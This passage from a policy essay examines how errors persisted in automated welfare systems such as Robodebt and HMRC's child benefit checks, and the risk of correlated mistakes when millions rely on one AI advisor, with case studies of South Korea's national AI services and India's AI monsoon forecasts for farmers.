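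When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved that check to the end of the process, after families had already lost their payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that experienced staff were not available and that HMRC judged the check too difficult for the temporary workers it brought in. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began. As a result, HMRC could suspect a family because of an absence that ended before the child was born.

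By October, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants under an anti-fraud scheme. One wrongly flagged family had a child who had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. People in Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), said about 14,400 families were eligible and about 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry were eligible.

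HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025. It taught the temporary staff a simpler version of the tax check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let other families confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain. It backdated the missing payments, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people. The scheme restarted in March 2026 with the check back in place. Families now have a month to reply before they lose any money.

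The table compares how long each fault continued after a clear warning.

| System | Clear warning | Fault stopped | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014, legal advice | November 2019 | 5 years |
| MiDAS | April 2015, federal lawsuit | August 2015 | 4 months |
| Dutch childcare benefit | March 2017, internal memo | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
| British child benefit | Early October 2025, surge in calls | End of October 2025 | About 4 weeks |

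These intervals depend on what counts as a warning. Michigan claimants had contested findings before anyone sued, and the Home Office had cautioned about travel data at least two years before the British rollout. A lot of harm can also happen in a short interval. HMRC was opening cases fastest just as the problem became obvious, and more than 10,000 of the suspensions, over two-fifths of the total, date from the week of 13 October or later.

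### How known errors persist

In all four cases the agency required people to prove it wrong. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers who found a discrepancy examined the file and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, and had had no reason to keep the payslips. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that the system had "shifted complex fact finding" to the individual. British families had a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Those who had travelled to Europe, probably most of them, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

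Moving the burden of proof also distorts the figures an agency uses to judge itself. Suppose it flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 are eligible, and treats anyone who fails to prove eligibility as ineligible. If 90% of the eligible people manage to prove it, the agency records 460 ineligible claims. If a longer form cuts that share to 60%, it records 640. The system then appears much better at finding improper claims, although the same people are eligible.

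A pilot in Britain may also have classed eligible families as ineligible. The National Audit Office calculates that HMRC found 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot to be ineligible, but only 38% in the larger rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone. Some families may have lied on the telephone, or the pilot may have ended payments to eligible families who could not produce the documents, which would have made its rate too high. It is not possible to tell from the published figures which explanation is right, and other parts of the process changed as well. HMRC had used the pilot's high rate to justify suspending payments before asking questions, and to forecast savings of £14 for every pound spent.

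Human decision-makers add little unless they can see different evidence and have the authority to stop a decision. A whistleblower at Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, reported in 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. In Michigan, no one checked the results at all. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff had made every suspension by hand. This did not protect the families, because the staff were working from the same travel records and no longer had the tax check that would have corrected them.

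Complaints reached the agencies, but they usually corrected only the case in question. Australians who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the responsible minister counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled against averaging. On 8 March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings that explained why the method was unlawful. The department neither changed its method nor appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal would have published its decisions on a further appeal, but first-level rulings stayed private. People who won were therefore freed from their debts, while others kept receiving the same demands with no way of learning about the rulings.

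An agency that monitors complaints can still miss a fault if it counts them in the wrong group. HMRC saw no increase in complaints about child benefit as a whole, because a few thousand angry families barely changed the total among nearly seven million. But calls from the families under investigation rose from 4% of active cases in mid-September to 13% by the end of the month and 19% in early November. HMRC tracked those calls but had expected an increase as the scheme grew, and it had no target for how claimants fared.

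The agencies judged these systems by the money they saved or recovered. The Australian budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. The royal commission found that senior staff defined success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. The pilot had suggested that about 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but false debts counted towards the savings just as real ones did. In the Netherlands, the campaign against benefit fraud had to recover enough money to cover its own cost. Under such targets, an official who reported the fault would also have been reporting that the savings did not exist.

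Sometimes an agency does not know how large its own error is. BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC told Parliament in November 2025 it had confirmed the eligibility of about 3,600 families whose Child Benefit it had suspended. By January the reported figure was 17,000, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In March HMRC found that staff had recorded some results wrongly and reduced the figure to 13,700. The scheme had fewer than 24,000 cases and a file on each, but HMRC was only just reaching a reliable count five months after the suspensions stopped.

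### Were these failures of technology?

Many lawyers and officials who have studied these cases would object to calling them failures of automation. Robodebt's software did its arithmetic correctly when it divided by 26. Lawyers had identified the legal flaw before anyone wrote the code, and a clerk doing the same calculation by hand would have broken the same law. On this view, the causes were political and legal: ministers wanted savings, officials withheld unwelcome advice, and the people affected were too poor or too stigmatised to fight back.

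In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman then reported in April that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it ran for another two and a half years. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had sponsored the proposal and later became prime minister.

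Judges also took a harsher view of the scheme as more documents came out. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The judge remarked that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Five years later, with the royal commission's documents available, a different judge of the same court described the decision to continue the scheme after 2017 as "clearly disreputable".

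The political explanation accounts well for how long Robodebt lasted, but less well for how many people it harmed. In earlier years, department officers had individually examined about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and its savings depended on taking staff out of most cases. Officers had long used averaging, but sparingly and often with the recipient's agreement. Compliance officers' limited time had kept the damage from such shortcuts small, and automation removed that limit without any change in the law.

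The British case fits the political explanation least well. Parliament had authorised the use of the data, the law on residence was clear, and the auditors reported no concealment. An internal review found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme and that staff at a workshop had dropped the tax check without formally assessing the risk. HMRC also admitted the problem within weeks, perhaps partly because families notice a missing payment at once and child benefit goes to millions of households that newspapers and MPs care about. The people Robodebt targeted had more trouble being heard, partly because ministers had spent years describing welfare cheats.

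### What carries over to an AI advisor

All four systems led to decisions, and they mostly followed fixed rules. A faulty advisor is less dangerous in one respect, because people can ignore a chatbot's answer. Robodebt could withhold part of people's benefits or seize their tax refunds even when they were certain they owed nothing.

Unlike a decision, bad advice may leave no record. Australia could return money to 381,000 people because it had a file on every debt. If a chatbot wrongly tells a thousand people that they do not qualify for a benefit, they don't apply, as happened to Hansen after a conversation in a Social Security office, and a tribunal has no decision to overturn. People also have less reason to look for a mistake when they are politely told they are not eligible than when they receive a demand for A$6,435.

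Errors in earlier automated welfare systems were easier to reconstruct than a chatbot's would be, because those systems applied fixed rules. Anyone with Robodebt's averaging formula and a person's wage records could calculate the false debt exactly. A chatbot's answers vary, so investigators would need the conversations themselves to learn who had received bad advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. A department could publish a chatbot's system prompt, but outsiders could not work out from it what advice a particular person had received.

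A chatbot's flexibility also has advantages, such as being able to ask whether someone worked the whole year before estimating an entitlement, which Robodebt's formula did not do. A well-run advisor might have helped people gather evidence against their debts or find the right appeal form.

The habits that let the old errors persist could easily return with a chatbot. A disclaimer that tells people to check the sources puts the burden of proof on them again. Engineers can correct one reported answer without checking how many others were wrong in the same way. If a department measures success by the fall in telephone calls, it counts a person who gives up after a wrong answer as a success, just as officials once counted a person who never returned the form as a fraud. Where chatbots replace call-centre staff, fewer people are left who might notice that the same complaint keeps coming in.

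An official advisor could also prolong a fault that began elsewhere in government. If Australia had run a chatbot in 2017 that answered only from official pages, a recipient who asked it about a Robodebt letter would probably have learned how to upload payslips and arrange repayments. The answer would have passed any test of whether it matched its sources. But it would not have mentioned that a tribunal had found such debts unlawful, because the rulings were unpublished and the department's own pages treated the debts as valid. The royal commission has since recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security. A chatbot could then retrieve them, but only if the department that lost the case allowed it to search them.

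## Why one model's mistakes reach everyone together

Robodebt applied one formula to every file, so its mistakes were *correlated errors*, meaning that if it got one person's case wrong, it was more likely to get others wrong in the same way. A default advisor built on one language model also produces correlated errors, though less regularly than a formula does.

### Three forms of correlated error

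In the simplest case, the model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, just as an official page can give every reader an old payment rate. Anyone who knows the right figure can spot the error.

A bias that runs across many subjects is harder to see. Suppose training has left a model inclined to omit exceptions to rules. A parent who works abroad isn't told about an exception in the childcare rules, and a widow isn't told about one in the pension rules. The two answers look unrelated, so specialists who find these gaps will probably treat them as separate problems. The bias may also affect the same household several times, because people with unusual circumstances often need exceptions in several subjects.

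A single update, such as an edit to the system prompt or a switch of models, can also introduce errors for everyone at once. A gradual rollout would give early users time to notice a problem and warn the rest.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose *N* people each ask one question, and each has a probability *p* of receiving a harmful wrong answer. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two people's errors. Each person contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number harmed, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes *ρp*(1 − *p*). The total is

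*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

If one person has received a wrong answer, the probability that another given person does too rises from the error rate *p* to *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.05, it rises from 1% to about 6%.

The table applies the formula to a service that a million people use each week, with an error rate of 1%. The last column gives one pattern of errors that fits each correlation.

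| *ρ* | Average number harmed | Standard deviation | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | About 100 | Close to 10,000 every week |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | About 22,000 | Nobody in five weeks out of six, 60,000 in the other |
| 1 | 10,000 | About 99,500 | Nobody in 99 weeks out of 100, everyone in the other |

The average is the same in every row, but the number harmed in a given week varies far more as the correlation rises. Population size also matters, because the formula multiplies *ρ* by *N* − 1. In an advice office with 100 clients, a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation only from about 1 to 2.4. Among a million people, the same correlation raises the standard deviation more than 200-fold, and even a correlation of 0.0001 raises it tenfold.

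The formula treats every pair of people alike, but real faults cluster among people with similar questions. It also describes uncertainty before anyone knows which faults exist, so it is most useful to an official deciding whether to launch a service or approve an update. Once a page contains an error, that error affects everyone who needs the page. No operator of a government chatbot appears to have published an estimate of *ρ*.

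### When clustering adds to the harm

If each wrong answer costs someone £50 and one person's loss doesn't affect anyone else's, the expected loss in the example is £500,000 a week however correlated the errors are. A government that cares only about this total has no reason to prefer many advisors to one.

Correlation between errors matters when one person's loss makes another's worse. Suppose hospitals can absorb 20,000 unnecessary visits a week. If errors are independent, about 10,000 people turn up each week and the hospitals cope. If errors are correlated and 60,000 people turn up every sixth week instead, the hospitals have no room for 40,000 of them, and patients who need care have to wait too. Farmers who all sell in the same week can also push down the price they each receive. If the harm grows with the square of the number of people affected, the expected harm is about six times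 as large at a correlation of 0.05 as at zero, and 100 times as large at a correlation of 1.

Clustered mistakes also stop people from helping one another. A family that loses its crop may be able to borrow from neighbours who followed different advice. If ten households each have an independent 1% risk of ruinous advice, the chance that all ten are ruined is negligible, but it rises to 1% if they share one advisor whose errors are perfectly correlated.

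In other cases, clustering helps. Sixty thousand people with the same complaint in the same week are more likely to attract attention than ten thousand people with unrelated complaints. They can also share a lawyer, as Robodebt's victims did in their class action.

### How a better algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

A *monoculture* exists when all decisions or advice of one kind come from the same algorithm. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even in ordinary conditions, without an unusual event like a crop disease.

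In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough for two firms to both adopt it, whatever the other does, and yet produce worse hires overall than the firms' two private evaluators would have. Their proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

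For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Each firm's private evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, the two hires are worth an average total of 2.48 if the firms use their own evaluators and 2.47 if both use the algorithm. Either firm would still do worse if it gave up the algorithm while the other kept using it.

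The loss comes from the second firm's hire. If that firm uses the shared ranking, it takes the runner-up on a list that may have misplaced several candidates, whereas its own evaluator would assess the remaining candidates afresh.

This paradox depends on people competing for the same thing. Two parents who read about a childcare scheme aren't competing with each other, so a more accurate shared advisor is better for them on average. The paradox can return when many people follow the same recommendation and leave one another worse off by doing so, as when farmers all plant the same crop.

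### Failing the same person everywhere

The hiring model measures losses to firms, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures losses to the people whom algorithms judge. It defines *outcome homogenization* as the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people, all three would fail the same one person in a thousand by chance. If all three fail the same 20 people in a thousand, the measure is 20.

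The researchers trained models for different tasks on German credit records and American census records. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the data usually made the failures overlap more but hardly changed the error rates, so an operator who checks only accuracy would miss the difference. In the census experiment, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it as well.

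Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, the failures of classifiers built on the image model CLIP overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. On text, the overlap was greatest when they left the shared language model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. These systems were far simpler than current chatbots and gave no advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about a government advisor.

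With a single system the measure always equals 1, because there are no other systems whose failures could overlap with its own. But a national advisor answers questions on many subjects, so its operator could check whether the same people get wrong answers about childcare, tax and housing. America.gov says it doesn't save conversations, and a service like that would need volunteers who agreed to have their answers checked over several months.

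### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote the most thorough defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers three groups of objections, mainly as they apply to hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the choice of hiring algorithms affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. They are replying to critics who fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the runner-up at the first may be the best candidate left for the second.

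When many algorithms are in use, people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite. A critic might object that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are. If each of the available algorithms ranks some group last, relying on a single algorithm is more dangerous to such groups. If none does, a single algorithm cannot exclude a whole group in this way, but a mixture still might.

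Creel makes another version of the objection, which concerns people's chances. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm screens out can reasonably object if an easy alternative, such as some random selection, would give more of them human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan answer that human consideration is worth little to most people who still don't get the job. They add that a single algorithm can include randomness, and that equal chances are not obviously fair when some candidates are better qualified. Using many algorithms also doesn't guarantee that different people will miss out each year. If one firm ranks three people A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each takes only its first choice, B is left out even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

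A shared algorithm might reduce people's agency by preventing them from learning from one rejection and doing better at the next firm. The reply is that the algorithm can take account of new qualifications, and that allowing repeated applications tends to favour people with time and money. A shared algorithm might also encourage gaming by giving people only one target. But people can also game one firm's algorithm among many, and an average of several scores may be harder to game than any one of them.

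Hedden and Raghavan find more convincing the objection that many independent judgements contain more information than one judgement of the same quality. They reply that judgements are rarely independent in practice, and that firms have a reason to look for good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. A single algorithm can also be an *ensemble*, which combines the outputs of several others. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates. Separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

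Monoculture may also discourage exploration. Suppose people choose between two options, and everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people abandon it and never learn that it was better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population sharing one record is more likely to miss the better option than a population split into groups with separate records, because each group has its own chance to find it. They note that large platforms already try out uncertain options on purpose, and that some users ignore recommendations. In hiring, firms also have to try different people because they can't all employ the same one. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble lost the least overall.

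### What survives when the product is advice

The reply to the exclusion objection depends on there being a fixed number of places that people cannot share. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it is weaker without that limit, and they leave medicine to later work. Most entitlements have no such limit. If an advisor wrongly tells 10,000 parents that they earn too much for help with childcare, the money doesn't go to 10,000 other parents, so every wrong answer adds to the number of people who lose out. The reply still works for cases like a social housing waiting list, where another family moves up when one fails to apply.

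The exclusion objection is therefore stronger for advice than for hiring. But extra advisors directly protect only people who consult more than one. If three advisors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a parent who asks all three gets three wrong answers once in a thousand cases. A parent who asks only one has a 10% risk of a wrong answer, whether the country has one advisor or fifty. People who can consult only one advisor benefit indirectly, when a neighbour, charity or journalist has used a different one and notices the discrepancy.

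Comparing answers also helps more on some subjects than on others. A parent who gets conflicting answers about a benefit can spend an hour or so applying anyway and let the agency decide, but a farmer has no equally safe choice when the answers about a pesticide conflict.

A pesticide manufacturer could gain a great deal from getting its product recommended, and a large effort to manipulate the advisor would be worthwhile if the whole country used the same one. A claimant gains little from tricking an advisor, because an official still has to rule on the claim.

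The argument about exploration becomes stronger, at least where the best advice is uncertain. Any number of farmers can plant the same variety, so nothing forces them to try another. If one advisor recommends the same seed to all of them, their harvests will provide little evidence about the alternatives. Field trials can provide that evidence, but somebody has to pay for them. The problem doesn't arise for questions about official rules, such as income limits, because answering them doesn't require experiments.

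A single service could gain some of the benefits of variety by putting each question to several models and sending disagreements to a human expert. The gain depends on how different the models' errors are. If the models produce numerical estimates whose errors have correlation *r*, averaging *k* of them leaves a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of the original error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging can't remove more than 40% of the variance, however many models are used. Everyone would also still get the same combined answer, so errors could become rarer without becoming less correlated between users. The models might also all rely on the same outdated page.

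### Do rival models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

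Those models are now old, but if the pattern has held, newer models make fewer mistakes and share more of the ones that remain. Some of the agreement may come from the tests, because accurate models will give the same "wrong" answer when the answer key is mistaken. The tests also had fixed answers, unlike conversations in which a chatbot might omit an exception. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a second company's model is an independent check, whether for a citizen comparing answers or for an operator using one model to grade another.

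In the earlier example of a million users with a correlation of 0.05, splitting the users equally among three suppliers with unrelated errors reduces the standard deviation of the number harmed from about 22,000 to about 13,000. If the correlation between users of different suppliers is 0.03, it falls only to about 19,000. The average number harmed is 10,000 in both cases, because using several suppliers does not make any of them more accurate.

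*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a mathematical paper, examines whether developers can avoid shared failures when they have only one dataset. For models that sort cases into two classes, it distinguishes two causes of failure, one of which is the random choices made during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can help with these errors. If the training method is stable enough, the chance that every model fails a particular person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

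Other errors occur because the data don't represent someone's situation. Suppose a group makes up one in 10,000 of the population, and a developer trains several models on the records of 10,000 randomly chosen people. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every model may fail the group's members. Retraining on the same records can't supply the missing information. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 46,000 records.

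Government advisors can have the same problem with official pages. If no page explains the childcare rules for a parent who works abroad, three suppliers that rely on those pages may all fail that parent. Using several suppliers protects people better against the quirks of one model than against a gap in the documents.

### South Korea's three national services

South Korea has chosen several suppliers for its national AI service, open to all 52 million residents. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are completing final reviews. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) reports that people will be able to use SK Telecom's service by telephone and text message, Kakao's through the messenger KakaoTalk, and KT's on television. Each service will display its own name beside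 the shared brand, "AI for All".

The government also wants the project to support Korean AI developers. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that the July bidding terms required at least half of the models in a service to be independently trained Korean models. At least 30% of a service's model usage had to go to Korean models from other companies. The three operators the ministry chose in August still had to use other companies' models as well as their own. The table shows the models listed in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026).

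| Lead company | Its own model | From Upstage | From Motif Technologies | From LG AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 | Motif 3 | K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Solar Pro 4 | Motif 3 | None listed |
| Kakao | Kanana | None listed | None listed | EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 |

The rule on outside models makes each service less dependent on any one model, but it also makes the services more alike. A fault in Motif 3 could appear in both SK Telecom's and KT's answers, and a fault in K-EXAONE 2.0 could appear in both SK Telecom's and Kakao's. The size of the overlap depends on how many questions each service sends to these models, which the list does not show.

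The rule, intended to spread business among Korean developers, may also have kept out a supplier and left the national service with one fewer distinct model. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, has its own model, HyperCLOVA X, but did not take part. Nam reports that Naver was concerned about the tight schedule and the obligation to use other companies' models, among other things.

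Korean models may still add useful variety for people who already use foreign ones, because they will be able to compare the answers. Nam cites a government estimate that about 23 million Koreans use generative AI, and most rely on overseas services such as ChatGPT. People who are new to AI will probably use whichever service comes with their telephone, messenger or television. 최 and 윤 (2026) report in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that SK Telecom's service is meant to let older people call or text a number without installing an app. The other two services offer little direct protection from its mistakes to a caller who never tries them.

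The price could affect how many people compare answers. 최 (2026) reports in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* that President Lee Jae Myung argued on 1 December for charging users, possibly with refunds in local currency. The science minister said the next day that the services would be free. If all three are free, a person can put the same question to each. Separate subscriptions would discourage this, even if the government later refunded the money.

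The operators plan to begin with general chatbots and, from 2027, add specialised agents that can carry out tasks such as booking train tickets. In late November, the government agency NIPA was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the three groups. At launch, NIPA could measure how independent the groups' chatbots are by asking them all the same questions and publishing how often they make the same mistake.

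### One repair for everyone

A single model has a considerable advantage over thousands of human advisers, because its operator can correct every future answer with one repair. Human staff may not follow a new instruction, just as the representative in Hansen's case did not follow the agency's handbook. A language model may not follow one reliably either, but its operator can test the change on thousands of questions before releasing it.

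A large service can also gather evidence of a rare fault more quickly. If a fault affects one question in 10,000, a national service that answers 100,000 questions a day will give about ten bad answers a day. A local service that answers 1,000 a day would take about 100 days to give that many. The national operator can therefore see the pattern sooner, if somebody checks the answers and groups related errors. Hedden and Raghavan note that bias may also be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on a single algorithm.

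With several suppliers, each may have to find and repair its own version of the fault. But a government can withdraw one supplier's service and move its users to another, if the others have enough capacity and don't share the fault. With a single service, there is no other supplier to move users to, and any repair, good or bad, reaches them equally quickly.

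## Farm advice sent to millions

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers weekly text messages forecasting when the monsoon rains would begin in their area. Precision Development (2025), the nonprofit that designed the messages, calls this the world's largest targeted delivery of AI weather forecasts to farmers. Because the ministry broadcast the forecasts, a fault in the forecasting system could have reached all these farmers within a week.

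### Choosing a forecast

If farmers without irrigation sow after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings die. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, therefore define the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell that is as rainy as usual for the place, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere.

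*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models with a conventional one that calculates the physics of the atmosphere. AI models learn from decades of weather records and need little computing power to run, so the researchers could test most of them on seasons as far back as 1965. They dropped FuXi-S2S because they could not run it on current weather data, GraphCast because it was not accurate far enough ahead, and FuXi because it predicted no start to the rains in some summers. GenCast did well but needed about 100 times as much computing as the others, too much to test on many seasons. That left NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

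The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, announced that these two models consistently outperformed the others. Masiwal and colleagues were more cautious in the research article, finding that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and that they had too few seasons for a firm ranking. Practical limits determined much of the choice of models.

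The choice of measure also mattered. Developers train these models to minimise average error in short forecasts for the whole globe, but Indian farmers need something different. A model can have a small average error in days and still raise many false alarms, and one false alarm can lead a farmer to lose the whole crop. Most wrong forecasts come from a lack of knowledge. But if an operator picked a model for its average error and ignored the false alarms, that would be closer to an alignment failure, because the system would be optimising for a score that differs from what farmers need.

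### Adding what farmers already know

A farmer who looks outside on 26 June knows whether the rains have started. A forecast that ignores this can be worse than the farmer's own guess. Aitken and colleagues therefore began with a statistical model that takes 124 years of rainfall records and rules out the dates that have already passed:

P(rains start next week, given none yet) = P(rains start next week) ÷ P(no start by now).

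In one region, the records alone give a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years (9 ÷ 0.42).

The researchers then combined this model with the rainfall forecasts from NeuralGCM and AIFS. Their formula gives a probability for each of the next four weeks and for any later date. They fitted it to past seasons to set how much weight each source gets at each forecast range, so a model's forecast of rain next week counts for more than its forecast of dry weather in a month. A predicted wet spell also counts for more on dates when sustained rains usually begin. The AI models' probabilities were generally too high, and the fitting corrects this too.

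Over the 2000 to 2024 seasons, the blend's one-week forecasts had a Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened) about 15% better than the statistical model's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks. Beyond one week, the AI models alone did not reliably beat the statistical model, which represents what an attentive farmer would already expect. Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send out a forecast that fails to beat the statistical model, because some people will follow it instead of their own better judgement.

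### The pause of 2025

The 2025 monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, which gave people elsewhere reason to expect early rain too. On 29 May it stopped moving north, for 20 days according to Precision Development. Masiwal and colleagues report that both AI models, run on data from 20 May, had predicted the early rain in the south and the long dry period after it. In that unusual year, the blended forecasts scored about 20% better than a forecast based only on historical dates.

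Delivery went less well than the forecasting. The programme divided the country into squares roughly 200 kilometres across and sent messages to 28 of them. In seven squares, the rains had started before the first message went out, and in five more, one message arrived one to three days after the start. These messages were late because the ministry kept sending forecasts until IMD declared that the monsoon had arrived, and IMD uses a different definition. Aitken and colleagues left the late forecasts out of their evaluation, which is reasonable for judging a model, but a service's record should count them because a late forecast is still a bad one for a farmer.

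The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that 31–52% of farmers in follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, mostly how they prepared land, when they sowed, and which crops and supplies they chose. If the same share of all 38.8 million recipients had done so, between 12 and 20 million farmers would have changed their plans. That estimate is probably too high, since the surveys covered only two of 13 states and people who remember a message may be more willing to discuss it. The bureau gives neither the number of farmers surveyed nor the share who would have changed their plans anyway.

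An earlier trial provides firmer evidence that farmers act on such forecasts. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues, in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), randomly chose which of about 250 Indian villages would receive a forecast of when the rains would start. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more on supplies such as fertiliser. The trial used a different forecast from the 2025 programme's, so it is stronger evidence for sending forecasts in general than for that programme.

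The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the blended forecast and co-founded Precision Development, estimates that the programme probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. A text message costs so little that a small average gain per farmer could produce that return, but the estimate is a projection by someone closely involved.

### A new system in 2026

Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* describes a government plan to follow the 2025 forecast by bringing the work in-house and adding models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. In May 2026 IMD launched a system that combines conventional weather models with AI. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the system issues forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions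 of districts. The minister gave its margin of error as about four days.

In the season that followed, the monsoon reached Kerala on 4 June, nine days later than IMD had forecast. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) argues that if a forecast for a whole coastline can miss by nine days, one for a single farm can miss by more. Vikaspedia's *South West Monsoon Updates* records that June brought only 65% of the usual rain, although the monsoon had covered the country by 9 July, close to the normal date. IMD's forecast for the whole season was more accurate. It predicted 90% of average rainfall, give or take 4 points, and *Monsoon 2026 report card* (Dayanidhi, 2026) puts the season at 12% below normal.

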